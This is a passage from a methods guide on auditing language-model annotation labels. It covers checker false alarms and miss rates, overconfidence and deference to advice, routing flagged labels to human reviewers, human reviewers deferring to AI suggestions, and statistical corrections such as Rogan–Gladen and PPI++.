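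The content of the criticism was more useful. Pradhan and Goley recorded how often a model named the actual flaw in a claim with impossible figures. Depending on the model, the rate was 95% to 100% for the narrow confidence interval and 20% to 97% for a correlation too high to be credible. For a p-value smaller than the statistical test could produce, no model exceeded 23%. An auditor could therefore ignore general misgivings and count only objections that cite a particular rule and the words that break it. It is uncertain how well this would work, because their test did not measure how often models name a specific but imaginary flaw in a sound claim.

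Warnings in the prompt had mixed effects. In another experiment, the models read a discussion among four disagreeing sources, then gave their own estimate. A score of 0 meant the estimate matched the other sources' consensus, and 1 meant it matched the source under test. A prompt that listed the exact statistical checks to perform reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's score for impossible statistics from 0.64 to 0.19, but also reduced its score for valid ones from 0.72 to 0.42. Pradhan and Goley conclude that warnings produce blanket scepticism without real discernment.

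A checklist telling the model to verify that the statistics were consistent seems to have helped two models distinguish impossible statistics from valid ones. Opus 4.5's trust score fell from 0.67 to 0.43 for impossible statistics but only from 0.68 to 0.63 for valid ones. GPT-5.4's fell from 0.48 to 0.26 for impossible statistics and from 0.58 to 0.54 for valid ones. For three other models, the checklist left trust in impossible statistics about the same or raised it, and raised trust in valid ones more. A general instruction to think critically had no meaningful effect on any model.

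Statistical claims in a business discussion differ greatly from codebook labels, and the models here were reviewing text that they had not written. But a researcher can easily put the same demand into an audit by asking "What is wrong with this label?" The prompt for the council messages doesn't include that question, but it does require the checker to name another label that might fit. This could lower some ratings, even though the checker can still give 20 out of 20. To test this, the researcher can run the prompt with and without that line on 50 labels that the coders agree are correct, and compare the number of flags.

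### Small flaws and open readings

A checker sometimes finds a fault that is real but too small to matter. GPT-4o tended to do this when it reviewed its own codes for the Apache emails, so the prompt told it not to reject a code over one weak reason. A study of translations from Pali, the language of an early Buddhist canon, shows how many false alarms this can cause.

For Metzger (2026), in *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, a panel of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged 3,000 translations by three other models. Each judge saw the Pali text, the translation and a published human translation. It classed the new translation as valid, as containing a minor error, or as containing a major error that changes the meaning. A translation counted as wrong if at least two judges found an error. Metzger, who has formal training in Pali,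 then judged 500 of the translations. The published figures allow a full reconstruction of the results:

| Metzger's verdict | Panel: valid | Panel: minor error | Panel: major error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 208 | 96 | 6 | 310 |
| Minor error | 4 | 69 | 26 | 99 |
| Major error | 1 | 5 | 85 | 91 |

The panel flagged 185 of the 190 translations that Metzger judged wrong (97.4% sensitivity) and 102 of the 310 valid ones (a 33% false-alarm rate), so 64.5% of its flags were correct. On these 500 translations, it flagged valid translations more often than it missed wrong ones, both by count and by rate.

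In 96 of the 102 false alarms, the panel had found only a minor error. If a researcher flagged only translations in which the panel found a major error, the false-alarm rate for valid translations would fall from 33% to 2%. The panel would still catch 85 of the 91 major errors, but only 26 of the 99 minor ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the minor errors matter for the research.

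The 97.4% calls for some caution because the 500 translations were not a random sample. Metzger chose most of them using the panel's verdicts and other risk scores, to include many difficult cases. The panel had flagged 57% of these 500 but only 18% of the full 3,000. Weighting each column of the table by its share of the 3,000 gives roughly 200 over-flags and 58 under-flags, a false-alarm rate of 8% and a miss rate of 14%. The panel would then be conservative only in the sense that it made more over-flags than under-flags. This estimate is rough, because the miss rate depends on just five translations and the selection was not random within the columns either, but it suggests that the panel's false-alarm rate was lower and its miss rate higher than the raw figures imply.

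A model that audits its own labels will probably miss more errors than this panel, because it has no human answer to compare with and may repeat the misreading that led to the error. The problem with minor errors should carry over to self-audits more directly. For example, if a resident asks the city to fix a streetlight and adds a question about opening hours, REPAIR is the right label because the codebook's rule is to label the main request. A checker might still fault the label for leaving out the question. The audit prompt should therefore define what makes a label wrong, or have the model record small reservations separately from the rating.

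It can also be unclear whether there is an error at all. Metzger notes that the line between a valid variation and a minor error is partly a matter of judgement, especially in passages open to interpretation. Another expert in Pali might have agreed with the panel on some of the 96 disputed cases. Ambiguous cases do not always produce false alarms. One question in the cybersecurity audit by Berriche and colleagues asked for the severity score of a software flaw, and the official US database held two assessments. The official answer matched one of them, and most models' answers matched the other. GPT-5.4 judged that the description of the flaw supported the models' answer and recorded the official one as wrong. If it had judged that the description supported the official answer, the flag would have counted as a false alarm.

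### Backing down when challenged

A model may also lower its confidence because somebody disagrees. In the experiment with city latitudes, Kumaran and colleagues compared Gemma 3 12B's reaction to advice with the reaction Bayes' theorem prescribes. They measured the model's confidence from its token probabilities, and the prompt stated how often the adviser was right.

Suppose a model is 80% confident in one of two answers, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other. The model's confidence should then be

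(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.38

or about 63%, a drop of 17 points. When Gemma could not see its first answer, it reacted to opposing advice about 2.6 times as strongly as the theorem prescribes. In this example its confidence would fall by 43 points to 37%, and it would switch to the other answer. Advice that agreed with the model moved its confidence by about the right amount.

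Gemma switched answers even when the advice carried no information and should have had no effect. When the adviser was right 50% of the time on questions with two options, the same as a coin toss, Gemma switched more often than not unless its confidence in its first answer was above about 77%. Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o also gave too much weight to opposing advice.

Gemma was less likely to change its first answer when it could see it, and this effect more than offset its overreaction to opposing advice. After such advice, its final confidence in the first answer was about 30 points too low when that answer was hidden and 9 points too high when it was visible.

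When a model changes its answers under questioning, the results can become less accurate as well as less confident. In *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024), models' second answers to reasoning questions were often less accurate than their first, although the models also tended to overstate their confidence. An auditor who asks "Are you sure?" may therefore get doubts about correct labels without learning anything about the wrong ones.

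None of these experiments involved a codebook, and a neutral request for a rating contains no challenge. This explanation therefore applies mainly to audits in which the prompt mentions a dispute. When a researcher sends only contested labels to the checker, it seems safer not to mention that another coder disagreed, or to give that coder's reason as evidence without the verdict.

### Why wrong labels pass

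At least as much evidence shows the opposite fault, overconfidence. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), five models answered 10,000 reasoning problems. Their accuracy varied widely, but their stated confidence was mostly above 90%, and all five were overconfident on average.

Whether such ratings are too high depends on how hard the task is. People tend to be underconfident on easy tasks and overconfident on difficult ones. Xu, Wen and colleagues found in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* that the confidence of three models varied less with difficulty than people's does. A checker whose ratings averaged 90% on every task would be underconfident when 97% of the labels were correct and overconfident when 75% were. This may be why the model that rated its finished trivia answers at 78%, when 91% were right, looked underconfident, while models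 in other tests looked overconfident.

Asking a model to rate its confidence after the work is done, as an audit does, may not make the ratings more accurate. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study in which people and four language models estimated how well they would do on tasks such as trivia questions, and later how well they had done. Both groups tended to be overconfident beforehand, but only the people seemed able to adjust their estimates afterwards.

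Raising the threshold can make up for ratings that are all too high by the same amount, but it can't separate wrong labels from correct ones with the same high rating. In an extreme case reported by Kumaran (2026) in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Gemma 4 31B rated more than 98% of its answers to a set of difficult multiple-choice questions 100, although fewer than half were right. Flagging every answer rated below 100 would still have missed at least 96% of the wrong ones.

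Kumaran suggests that a model's stated confidence mostly reflects how likely the model is to give its answer rather than withhold it. Four models answered questions and rated their confidence in each answer. Later, each model saw its answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know". The ratings separated right answers from wrong ones only weakly, with an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.68, and in nearly every test they predicted the later decision better than they predicted correctness. Kumaran then removed the part of the ratings that the token probabilities could explain. The remaining part still predicted the decision but gave almost no information about correctness.

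If this is right, a checker can flag too many labels or too few for reasons unrelated to the labels themselves. In the same tests, the share of answers that a model withheld ranged from 6% to 83%. A model more inclined to withhold answers would presumably also give lower audit ratings. However, the models were judging their own answers to factual questions, and the finding may be weaker when a model rates a label in a fresh call and isn't told who assigned it.

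The position of the answer in the conversation has a clearer effect. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) had six open models rate every option of multiple-choice questions, with each option placed either in the model's own turn or in the user's message. The same option got a higher rating in the model's turn, by 18 points on average when the models gave a percentage and by 27 points when they chose from a list of phrases. With P(True), which uses token probabilities, the difference was 16 points.

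The effect varied widely. For percentages, it was 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35 points for Qwen3 30B. Moving the answer to the user's message also improved calibration in almost every case, because the ratings had been too high. This is another reason to rate labels in a fresh call. The effect is separate from self-preference, since the models had not chosen most of the options they rated.

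Models can also be lenient towards other models' work. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 models wrote feedback on 366 faulty student programs, and the same models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts had checked the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid, because it gave wrong advice or referred to code that did not exist. Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. On 1,000 items with that share of errors, such a judge would wrongly reject fewer than 37 valid items and accept more than 56 invalid ones, so it would err towards leniency even by count.

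Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strictest of the 14 judges. It rejected 53.5% of the invalid feedback and 16.2% of the valid feedback, which on the same 1,000 items would mean 150 over-flags and 35 under-flags. A reviewer would think this judge flagged far too much, yet it missed almost half of the errors. Pooling the judges' verdicts did not help much. A majority vote rejected only 19% of the invalid feedback, and rejecting an item whenever any four judges rejected it raised this to 31%.

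Such feedback is difficult to judge because the judge has to work out what the student intended and whether the proposed repair would work, and advice that sounds right can still fail. Checking a label against a written rule is usually easier, so the miss rates may be lower in a label audit. But the same difficulty arises when applying a codebook requires outside knowledge or judgments about intention or irony.

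In Shrestha's test with Amazon listings, GPT-4o-mini missed wrong manufacturer names mainly because it lacked knowledge of the companies. Most of the wrong names it passed belonged to small or unfamiliar publishers, which it accepted as plausible. All 43 of its false alarms were on listings that a simple comparison rule also flagged because the title did not contain the manufacturer's name. The model therefore never doubted a correct name that it could read in the title. When it had to rely on what it knew about companies, it both missed wrong names and doubted correct ones. The wrong names were swapped in at random and were often clearly out of place, so the model would probably miss more mistakes if they were subtler.

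A model can even identify a problem and then fail to act on it. The models that criticised every claim in Pradhan and Goley's review task accepted claims far more readily when they had to weigh several sources and produce an estimate. Adding impossible statistics to a source's argument increased its influence about 74% as much as adding valid statistics did. In one case, Sonnet 4.5's reasoning described a confidence interval as suspiciously narrow, but the model still gave the source significant weight. In an audit, the model should therefore only check labels, and not also summarise the text or draw conclusions from the labels.

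### Which way a check will err

The break-even accuracy makes these tests easier to compare, because it does not depend on how many labels were wrong in each one.

| Check | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metzger's panel, the 500 selected translations | 33% | 3% | 7% |
| GPT-4o-mini on manufacturers' names | 17% | 16% | 49% |
| The running example | 15% | 20% | 57% |
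| Metzger's panel, weighted to the 3,000 | 8% | 14% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro on programming feedback | 16% | 47% | 74% |
| GPT-4o on its own codes for emails | 8% | 24% | 75% |
| Most other judges of programming feedback | under 4% | over 75% | about 95% or more |

If 90% of the labels were correct, every check except the last would make more mistakes by flagging correct labels than by passing wrong ones. By rate, only the panel on its selected translations was clearly more likely to flag a correct label than to pass a wrong one, and GPT-4o-mini was about equally likely to do either. The common finding therefore holds mostly for counts, largely because most labels are correct. GPT-4o, the only model in the table that checked only its own labels, missed wrong labels three times as often as it flagged correct ones.

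High false-alarm rates are most likely when the prompt tells the checker to find a fault or to count every small flaw as an error, or when it mentions that someone disagrees with the label. Each gives the checker a reason to object that has little to do with whether the label is right. Texts with two defensible readings also cause false alarms if the reference label allows only one. Researchers can remove the first three causes by editing the prompt, and should do so before changing the model or the threshold.

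A checker is likely to miss a larger share of wrong labels when those labels are plausible and it lacks the information to reject them, when a label is presented as its own earlier answer, or when nearly all its ratings are at the top of the scale. Moving the label to a new call is an easy way to stop it from appearing as the checker's own answer. The other two problems are harder to fix, because a stricter prompt mostly adds objections to correct labels. They may require a clearer rule, a reference source or a different model that is more accurate on the subject.

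In the same audit, a checker told it must criticize may object to dozens of correct labels and still accept every label that follows from a misread rule. Reviewers who see the long list of false alarms might conclude that the check is too cautious, when it has missed the most systematic errors in the set.

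## Sending doubtful labels to human reviewers

A false alarm does little harm if a person checks the label before anybody changes it. In the running example, reviewers who read the 215 flagged labels correct 80 errors and confirm 135 labels that were already right. If they make no mistakes, accuracy rises from 90% to 98%. They would find only 21 or 22 errors in 215 labels drawn at random, and accuracy would rise to about 92%. They would have to read about 800 randomly drawn labels to correct 80 errors.

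### Setting the threshold

The simplest way to choose a threshold is by how many labels the reviewers have time to read. If they have time for 75, they read the 75 with the lowest ratings. At one minute per label, reviewing all 215 flagged labels takes a little over three and a half hours.

A budget fixed in advance may not suit the job, so it helps to compare costs as well. Reviewing a label is worthwhile if

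p × cost of a missed error > cost of one review

where p is the probability that the label is wrong. If a missed error costs as much as ten reviews, reviewers should read every label that has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. That probability should come from a test against human coders, because the ratings themselves may be poorly calibrated. The test described earlier gives these figures for the running example:

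| Reviewers read labels rated | Labels to read | Errors corrected | Accuracy afterwards | Extra reviews per extra error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | 75 | 50 | 95% | 1.5 |
| 0–12 | 215 | 80 | 98% | 4.7 |
| 0–14 | 311 | 86 | 98.6% | 16 |
| 0–20 (all) | 1,000 | 100 | 100% | 49 |

If the labels only feed a chart of monthly requests to the council, and correcting one is worth three minutes of a reviewer's time, only the labels rated 6 or lower are worth reading. If a correction is worth ten minutes, the threshold of 12 is right. But if a crew goes out for every REPAIR label, and a wrong one wastes an hour, the reviewers should read all 1,000 labels, so the audit saves no reviewing time.

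Whether to move the threshold depends on the labels close to it, so flag precision, which is an average over all flagged labels, is a poor guide. Of the 215 flagged labels, 37% are wrong, but only 21% of those rated 7 to 12 are wrong.

### When over-flagging is acceptable

Over-flagging is acceptable here because a flag doesn't change the label. If the researcher instead let the checker reverse all 215 flagged labels on a yes-or-no code, it would fix 80 errors but make 135 correct labels wrong, and accuracy would fall from 90% to 84.5%.

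False alarms become a problem when there are more flags than reviewers have time to check. At the same rates, a set of 100,000 labels would produce 21,500 flags, which would take about 360 hours to read. False alarms are also a problem when errors are rare. If only 10 of the 1,000 labels were wrong, reviewers would read almost 20 labels for each correction.

When the budget is too small to review every flagged label, numerical ratings are much more useful than plain verdicts. If reviewers can read only 100 of the 215 flagged labels and have only verdicts, they must pick at random and will find about 37 errors. With ratings, they can read the 75 labels rated 6 or lower and 25 of those rated 7 to 12, and will find about 55 errors.

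It also helps to check whether many flags have the same cause, such as a prompt that invites criticism or a gap in the codebook. If the checker marks 40 labels RULE GAP for the same missing rule, the coders can write the rule once and relabel those messages together.

### Checking the labels that passed

The 785 passed labels still contain 20 errors, some of them perhaps systematic, and reviewers who read only the flagged labels will never see them. Part of the budget therefore has to go to reviewing a random sample of the passed labels.

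If the reviewers read a random sample of 100 of the 785 passed labels and find no errors, they still can't rule out the 20 errors that are really there. A sample of that size would contain none of the 20 about 6% of the time. With 22 errors, the chance falls just below 5%, so by the usual 95% standard the reviewers can rule out 22 or more errors (2.8% of the passed labels). The "rule of three" gives a quick approximation. If n random labels contain no errors, the upper limit for the error rate is about 3/n, which is 3% here.

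The same result leaves the checker's sensitivity uncertain. The reviewers found 80 errors among the flagged labels, and the checker may have missed up to 21 more, so its sensitivity could be anywhere from 79% to 100%. To lower the limit from 21 missed errors to 7, reviewers would have to read about 245 passed labels without finding an error, which would be more work than reading all the flagged ones.

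Most samples of 100 would contain two or three of the 20 errors. Three errors would suggest about 24 in the whole passed set, with a wide margin of error. The errors may be more useful than the estimate. If all three break the same rule, the researcher can pull out every label that rule applies to. The reviewed labels can also help estimate the accuracy of the full set, as long as the researcher weights the flagged labels and the random sample differently.

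### HyPAC and its error guarantee

A threshold that looks safe in a test sample may let through more errors in the full set, simply by chance. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HyPAC*, add a safety margin to guard against this. The name is short for hybrid annotation with a PAC guarantee, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The method divides items among a fast and cheap model, a slower model that reasons at length, and people. It has five steps:

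1. Every item gets an uncertainty score from 0 to 1. The score can come from token probabilities or from the model's stated confidence.
2. The researcher draws a random calibration set from the data. Both models label all of it, and people label most of it. In the experiments people labelled a random 90%, and each of those items counted 1/0.9 times to make up for the rest.
3. Two thresholds divide the scores into three ranges. Items with low scores keep the fast model's label, those in the middle get the slow model's label, and those with high scores go to people. For each possible pair of thresholds, a program estimates the error rate that would result, counting every human label as correct.
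4. The program adds a margin to each estimate. For 95% confidence, the margin is 1.645 times the standard deviation of the errors, divided by the square root of the number of calibration items.
5. Among the pairs whose total stays within the researcher's error limit, the program picks the cheapest and applies it to the remaining items.

An audit with one set of labels and one group of reviewers needs only one threshold. Suppose the researcher accepts at most 5% errors, and people check 300 random labels from a large set that resembles the running example. If labels rated 12 or lower go to reviewers, 6 of the 300 labels (2%) stay wrong. The standard deviation is √(0.02 × 0.98) = 0.14, so the margin is 1.645 × 0.14 / √300, or 1.3 points. Adding this to the error rate gives 3.3%, which is within the limit. If only labels rated 6 or lower go to reviewers, 15 of the 300 (5%) stay wrong, and the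 total is 7.1%. The program would reject this threshold even though the measured error rate is exactly 5%.

The guarantee is that, for at least 95% of the calibration sets the researcher might have drawn, the expected error rate over all items is within the limit. It covers only the average, so most labels in a rare category could be wrong even when the overall error rate is within the limit.

The guarantee also depends on several assumptions. Human labels have to be correct, because the limit doesn't include people's mistakes. The calibration items have to come from the same data as the rest, and the models must not change in the meantime. The slow model has to be at least as accurate as the fast one at every level of the score. The margin in step 4 is an approximation for large samples, and Zeng and colleagues found that errors sometimes exceeded the limit more often than the guarantee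 allows. They also give stricter margins that hold for samples of any size but reduce the savings.

With two thresholds, the guarantee looks less secure than Zeng and colleagues suggest. The program compares many pairs of thresholds, and each has some chance of looking safe by luck. They argue that no correction is needed because errors can only increase as either threshold rises. That argument works if the candidates form a single line and the search starts with the safest and stops at the first failure. Their search goes through a grid from the riskiest pair down, so the chance of exceeding the limit may be higher than 5%. A simple safeguard is to check a fresh random sample once the thresholds are fixed.

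Zeng and colleagues tested the method on general knowledge, mathematics, logic puzzles and programming, with an error limit of 5%. When the scores came from token probabilities, the average error was between 3.3% and 4.5%, and the cost was 46% to 86% lower than if experts had labelled everything. These savings exclude the calibration set. Of the 500 mathematics problems, 300 were used for calibration, about 270 of them with human answers, and the reported saving of 78.5% applies only to the other 200. The method therefore suits large sets. For the 1,000 labels in the running example, checking 300 calibration labels would take longer than reading all 215 flagged labels.

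The guarantee holds for any score, but meeting it costs more when the score is poor. On the logic puzzles, combining the fast model with people saved 44% of the cost when the score came from token probabilities but 1% when it came from stated confidence, presumably because most puzzles then went to people. A researcher who has only stated confidence could see equally small savings.

### Confidence routing in social science

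None of those tests involved a codebook. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, September 2026) measured how well confidence separates good labels from bad ones on 18 annotation tasks with 7,977 items. The main results use 15 of the tasks. The paper mainly tested Jev, a commercial "decision model" that returns a label, a probability for every possible label and a confidence score, rather than writing text.

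The test had a minimum standard for routing, set in advance. On the median task, at least 85% of the labels with a confidence of 0.9 or higher had to be correct, and these labels had to make up at least 15% of the total. They made up 38%, but only 81.5% of them were correct. Their accuracy also varied widely between tasks. It was 97.5% for figurative language and 92% for dialect features of Indian English, but only 61% for predicting whether a conversation would turn toxic.

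The worst case was a task on empathy in online peer support. Jev gave 78% of its labels a confidence of at least 0.9, but only 38.3% of those were correct, compared with 37.1% of all its labels on the task. Sending the less confident 22% to human reviewers would have left about 48% of all the labels wrong, compared with about 49% if a random 22% had been sent, so the confidence score was almost useless for choosing which labels to review.

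All 19 language models in the comparison did badly on this task too. The best averaged an F1 of 0.31 across the categories, whereas an older classifier trained on human labels had reached 0.72. The human labels therefore follow a pattern that a program can learn, but the prompt apparently didn't convey it. Reviewing doubtful labels won't reveal this kind of misreading. A random sample of 20 confident labels would have revealed it, since about 12 would have been wrong.

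Jev's confidence scores were better calibrated on Indian English than on most other tasks of that type, with a calibration error of 0.063 compared with a median of 0.157 for the others. Ibrahim and Zaki had expected the scores to be less reliable there. Since researchers evidently can't predict where the scores will be unreliable, they recommend a small test against human labels for each new concept.

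A confidence threshold chosen for one model also can't be reused for another. On the median task, Claude Fable 5.1's self-rated confidence was at least 0.9 for 19% of the items, and 95% of those labels were correct. GPT-5.6 Luna's was at least 0.9 for 86% of the items, and 64% of those labels were correct. A cut-off of 0.9 would therefore send reviewers about four fifths of the items labelled by Claude Fable 5.1 and about one seventh of those labelled by GPT-5.6 Luna.

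All these models gave their confidence along with the label, so the results may differ when confidence is rated in a separate audit. Ibrahim and Zaki also sent Jev's doubtful items to a second model instead of people. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the second model and a threshold of 0.8, the combination cost 56% as much as Gemini alone and was nearly as accurate on the median task (67.4% compared with 67.8%). With the cheaper Gemma 4 31B and a threshold of 0.5, the combination was slightly more accurate than Gemma alone (63.8% compared with 62.6%). A second model could reduce the number of flagged labels that people have to review, but it wouldn't help with labels on which the first model is confidently wrong.

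### Using verdicts to order the review

A checker's verdicts can also set the order of review. Brunello and colleagues tested this in a simulation, using samples from the logic datasets FOLIO and MALLS in which two people had already checked every translation. The queue began with answers that a program couldn't read, followed by those marked "?", then "no", and finally "yes". The simulated reviewer corrected every wrong translation it reached, and the researchers recorded how much of each dataset it had to read before 90% of the translations were correct.

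A reviewer who read the items in random order had to read 76% of either dataset. Ordering them by Gemma 4 31B's verdicts reduced this to about 20% for FOLIO and 5% for MALLS. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini and its best prompt, the reviewer still had to read 46% of FOLIO. Brunello and colleagues also tried putting the longest sentences or formulas first, assuming these would contain more errors. This worked better than random order but much worse than using the verdicts.

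However, the order of review can't explain the whole saving. About 57.5% of FOLIO's translations were correct at the start, so a person who corrects 20% of the dataset can raise accuracy to 77.5% at most. The other 12.5 points must have come from new translations by Gemma that nobody had yet reviewed. For MALLS, which started at 58%, at least 27 of the 32 points gained came from the model. In an audit where labels stand until a person decides, reviewers would have had to read about a third of each dataset to reach the same accuracy, even with a perfect order.

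Accepting the model's corrections worked because so many of the original translations were wrong. On a third dataset, whose 213 translations were all correct, the same procedure introduced errors in up to 5% of the items. For a set that is already 90% correct, as in the running example, it is safer to use the verdicts only to order the review queue. Brunello and colleagues also recommend a small test on any new dataset or model, because their method relies on the checker rarely rejecting correct items.

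### Reviewers who defer to the model

The figures so far were calculated as if reviewers were always right, but people who see a model's suggestion often adopt it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured this effect in a preregistered experiment with 410 annotators. In the main part, annotators read 200 quotes from community conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, and marked which of 20 themes applied. Five people labelled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

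Among annotators who worked without help, the majority chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had suggested. Among those who saw the suggestions, the majority chose 81% to 87%, whether the suggestions appeared as a list, a list marked as coming from AI, or highlighted answers. Marking the list as coming from AI therefore did not prevent the increase. All five annotators agreed with GPT-4 on 8% of its suggestions when they worked without help and on 38% when the answers were highlighted. Agreement among reviewers who have all seen the same suggestion is therefore weak evidence that it is right.

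The suggestions did not save time either. Annotators spent about 54 seconds per quote without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with them, although part of the difference may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were.

The suggestions also changed what a researcher would conclude from the data. Unassisted annotators applied the theme of basing vaccine decisions on data to 4 quotes, while those who saw GPT-4's list applied it to 19. When Schroeder and colleagues scored the same GPT-4 answers against the assisted labels, the model's average F1 rose from 0.47 to 0.79. The themes were open to interpretation and the annotators were not experts, so some of the suggestions may have improved the labels. Still, labels from people who have seen a model's answer can't serve as an independent test of that model.

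The effort needed to disagree also matters. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one made fewer corrections and accepted more errors. In a label audit, confirming a label and changing it should therefore take the same effort, for example by having reviewers choose a label from the full list every time. Participants who were sceptical of AI also found errors more reliably than those who favoured it, and bonus payments for good work had no consistent effect.

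### Blind review or the model's objection

A reviewer of a flagged label could defer to the existing label or to the checker's objection. Neither experiment tested deference to the objection, but it could reduce accuracy. If reviewers saw the objections and corrected all 80 errors, but also accepted the objections to 27 of the 135 correct labels, the set would contain 47 errors instead of 20, and accuracy would be 95.3% instead of 98%. If they accepted 80 of the 135, or 59%, review would introduce as many errors as it corrected.

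Reviewers might defer that often on some tasks. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, the rise from 40% to at least 81% implies that roughly two thirds of the themes that unassisted annotators would have left out gained majority support when they were suggested. An objection based on a written rule should be easier to reject than a plausible theme, because the reviewer can look up the rule.

Deference also makes the checker look better than it is. Counting the 27 spoiled labels, reviewers would record 107 errors among the 215 flags, so flag precision would appear to be 50% instead of 37%. A researcher might then lower the false-alarm estimate and trust the checker too much.

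In a blind review, the reviewer chooses a label using the text and the codebook, without seeing the existing label or the objection. This prevents both kinds of deference, but it is slower. If it takes 50% longer, as in the sentiment study described earlier, the 215 labels take almost five and a half hours. Blind reviewers also make mistakes, and they may overlook the same codebook exception that the first annotator missed. If they misjudge 5% of the labels, they leave about 4 of the 80 errors in place and make about 7 correct labels wrong. Accuracy would then be 96.9%.

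The objection can point the reviewer to a rule or a phrase that is easy to miss. A sensible compromise is to let reviewers choose a label blind and show them the objection only if their choice differs from the existing label. With the 5% error rate above, reviewers would take a second look at about 83 of the 215 labels and could undo the 7 mistakes. This wouldn't help with the 4 errors they had accepted. If the researcher keeps both decisions, the number of changes after the second look also shows how strongly the objections influence the reviewers.

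Reviewers should decide on a label before seeing the objection to it if the label will later serve as a reference label or the code depends on interpretation, even if this takes longer. For a clear rule, such as the one about restoring something the city has removed, showing the objection straight away is less risky and may save time.

As in the test against human coders, the researcher should also shuffle the 215 flagged labels together with the random sample of 100 passed ones and hide which were flagged, so that reviewers apply the same standard to both.

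## Estimating accuracy and correcting results with the ratings

Some researchers only need to know how many labels are wrong, or whether the errors change a finding, such as the share of residents' messages that ask for a repair. A checker's flags and ratings can help with both, but only when combined with human labels.

### From flag rate to error rate

The share of labels that a checker flags usually differs from the share that are wrong. The checker in the running example flags 21.5% of the labels, although only 10% are wrong. Its false-alarm rate is 15%, so it would flag 15% of a set with no errors. The two shares match only when the number of correct labels it flags equals the number of wrong labels it misses.

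A researcher who has measured the checker's sensitivity (S) and false-alarm rate (F) on a human-coded sample can work backwards from the flag rate. If e is the share of labels that are wrong, then

flag rate = S × e + F × (1 − e) = F + (S − F) × e

and solving for e gives

e = (flag rate − F) / (S − F)

In the running example, this is (0.215 − 0.15) / (0.80 − 0.15) = 0.065 / 0.65 = 0.10. Statisticians call the formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on using an imperfect screening test to estimate how common a disease is.

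The formula adds little for these 1,000 labels, because the human-coded sample that measured the two rates already gives an estimate of about 100 wrong labels. It is more useful for later batches that no human has checked. If the same model labels another 1,000 messages and the checker flags 28% of them, the estimated error rate is 0.13 / 0.65, or 20%. If the checker flags 12%, the estimate is −4.6%. An impossible result like this means that the measured rates were imprecise or no longer apply.

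The formula can also give a plausible but wrong estimate. Suppose 20% of the new labels are wrong, but the errors are subtler and the checker catches only 60% of them. It will flag 24% of the batch, and the researcher will estimate an error rate of 14%.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the formula to correct results on 65,704 pairs of review items. GPT-5.4 had judged whether the two items in each pair, taken from different reviews of the same scientific paper, were similar. On 164 pairs with reference labels, it recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly called 3 of the other 94 similar. The researchers therefore subtracted 3.2 percentage points from the share it called similar and divided the result by 0.84. None of the 164 pairs came from two human-written reviews, so the researchers had to assume that GPT-5.4 made errors at the same rates on such pairs,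 which they call plausible but untested.

### When the two rates are close

The correction divides by S − F, so a small gap between the two rates magnifies any error in measuring them. Suppose the true false-alarm rate is 15%, but the human-coded sample gives 13%. For the running example's checker, the estimated error rate rises from 10% to 12.7%. A weaker checker with a sensitivity of 30% would flag 16.5% of the same labels, and the same mistake would raise its estimate to 20.6%. If the sample gave a false-alarm rate of 17% instead, the weaker checker's estimate would be −3.8%. When S and F are equal, the flag rate is the same however many labels are wrong, so it can't be used to estimate the error rate. For this reason, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the formula with the condition that S must exceed F.

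Choi and colleagues derive an approximate variance for the corrected estimate. In the terms used here, it is

[flag rate × (1 − flag rate) / N + e² × S(1 − S) / n₁ + (1 − e)² × F(1 − F) / n₂] / (S − F)²

where N is the number of labels the checker judged, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of wrong and correct labels used to measure S and F. With 1,000 new labels, 50 wrong ones and 150 correct ones, the standard error in the running example is about 4.6 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 19%. If people simply checked 200 of the new labels at random, the standard error would be 2.1 points and the interval about 6% to 14%. So the same amount of human work gives a much better answer without the checker.

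About three quarters of the variance comes from the false-alarm rate, which applies to nine labels in ten. The best split of the human work would be about eight correct labels for every wrong one. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* proposes choosing this split adaptively, which shortens the confidence interval. Having the checker judge more labels reduces only the first term in the brackets.

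Borrowing the two rates from another model's output can distort results more than a small sample can. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large judge two models' answers to biology questions. The gap was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B's, with an interval that included zero. Using one set of rates for both models made the comparison favour the wrong model with apparent confidence. In an audit, rates measured on GPT's labels may likewise be wrong for Claude's. Fiedler recommends measuring the gap separately for each model and reporting it with its uncertainty.

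Fiedler also tested an alternative called PPI++ (from "prediction-powered inference"), which copes better with a weak checker:

estimate = error rate in the human sample + λ × (flag rate in the full set − flag rate in the human sample)

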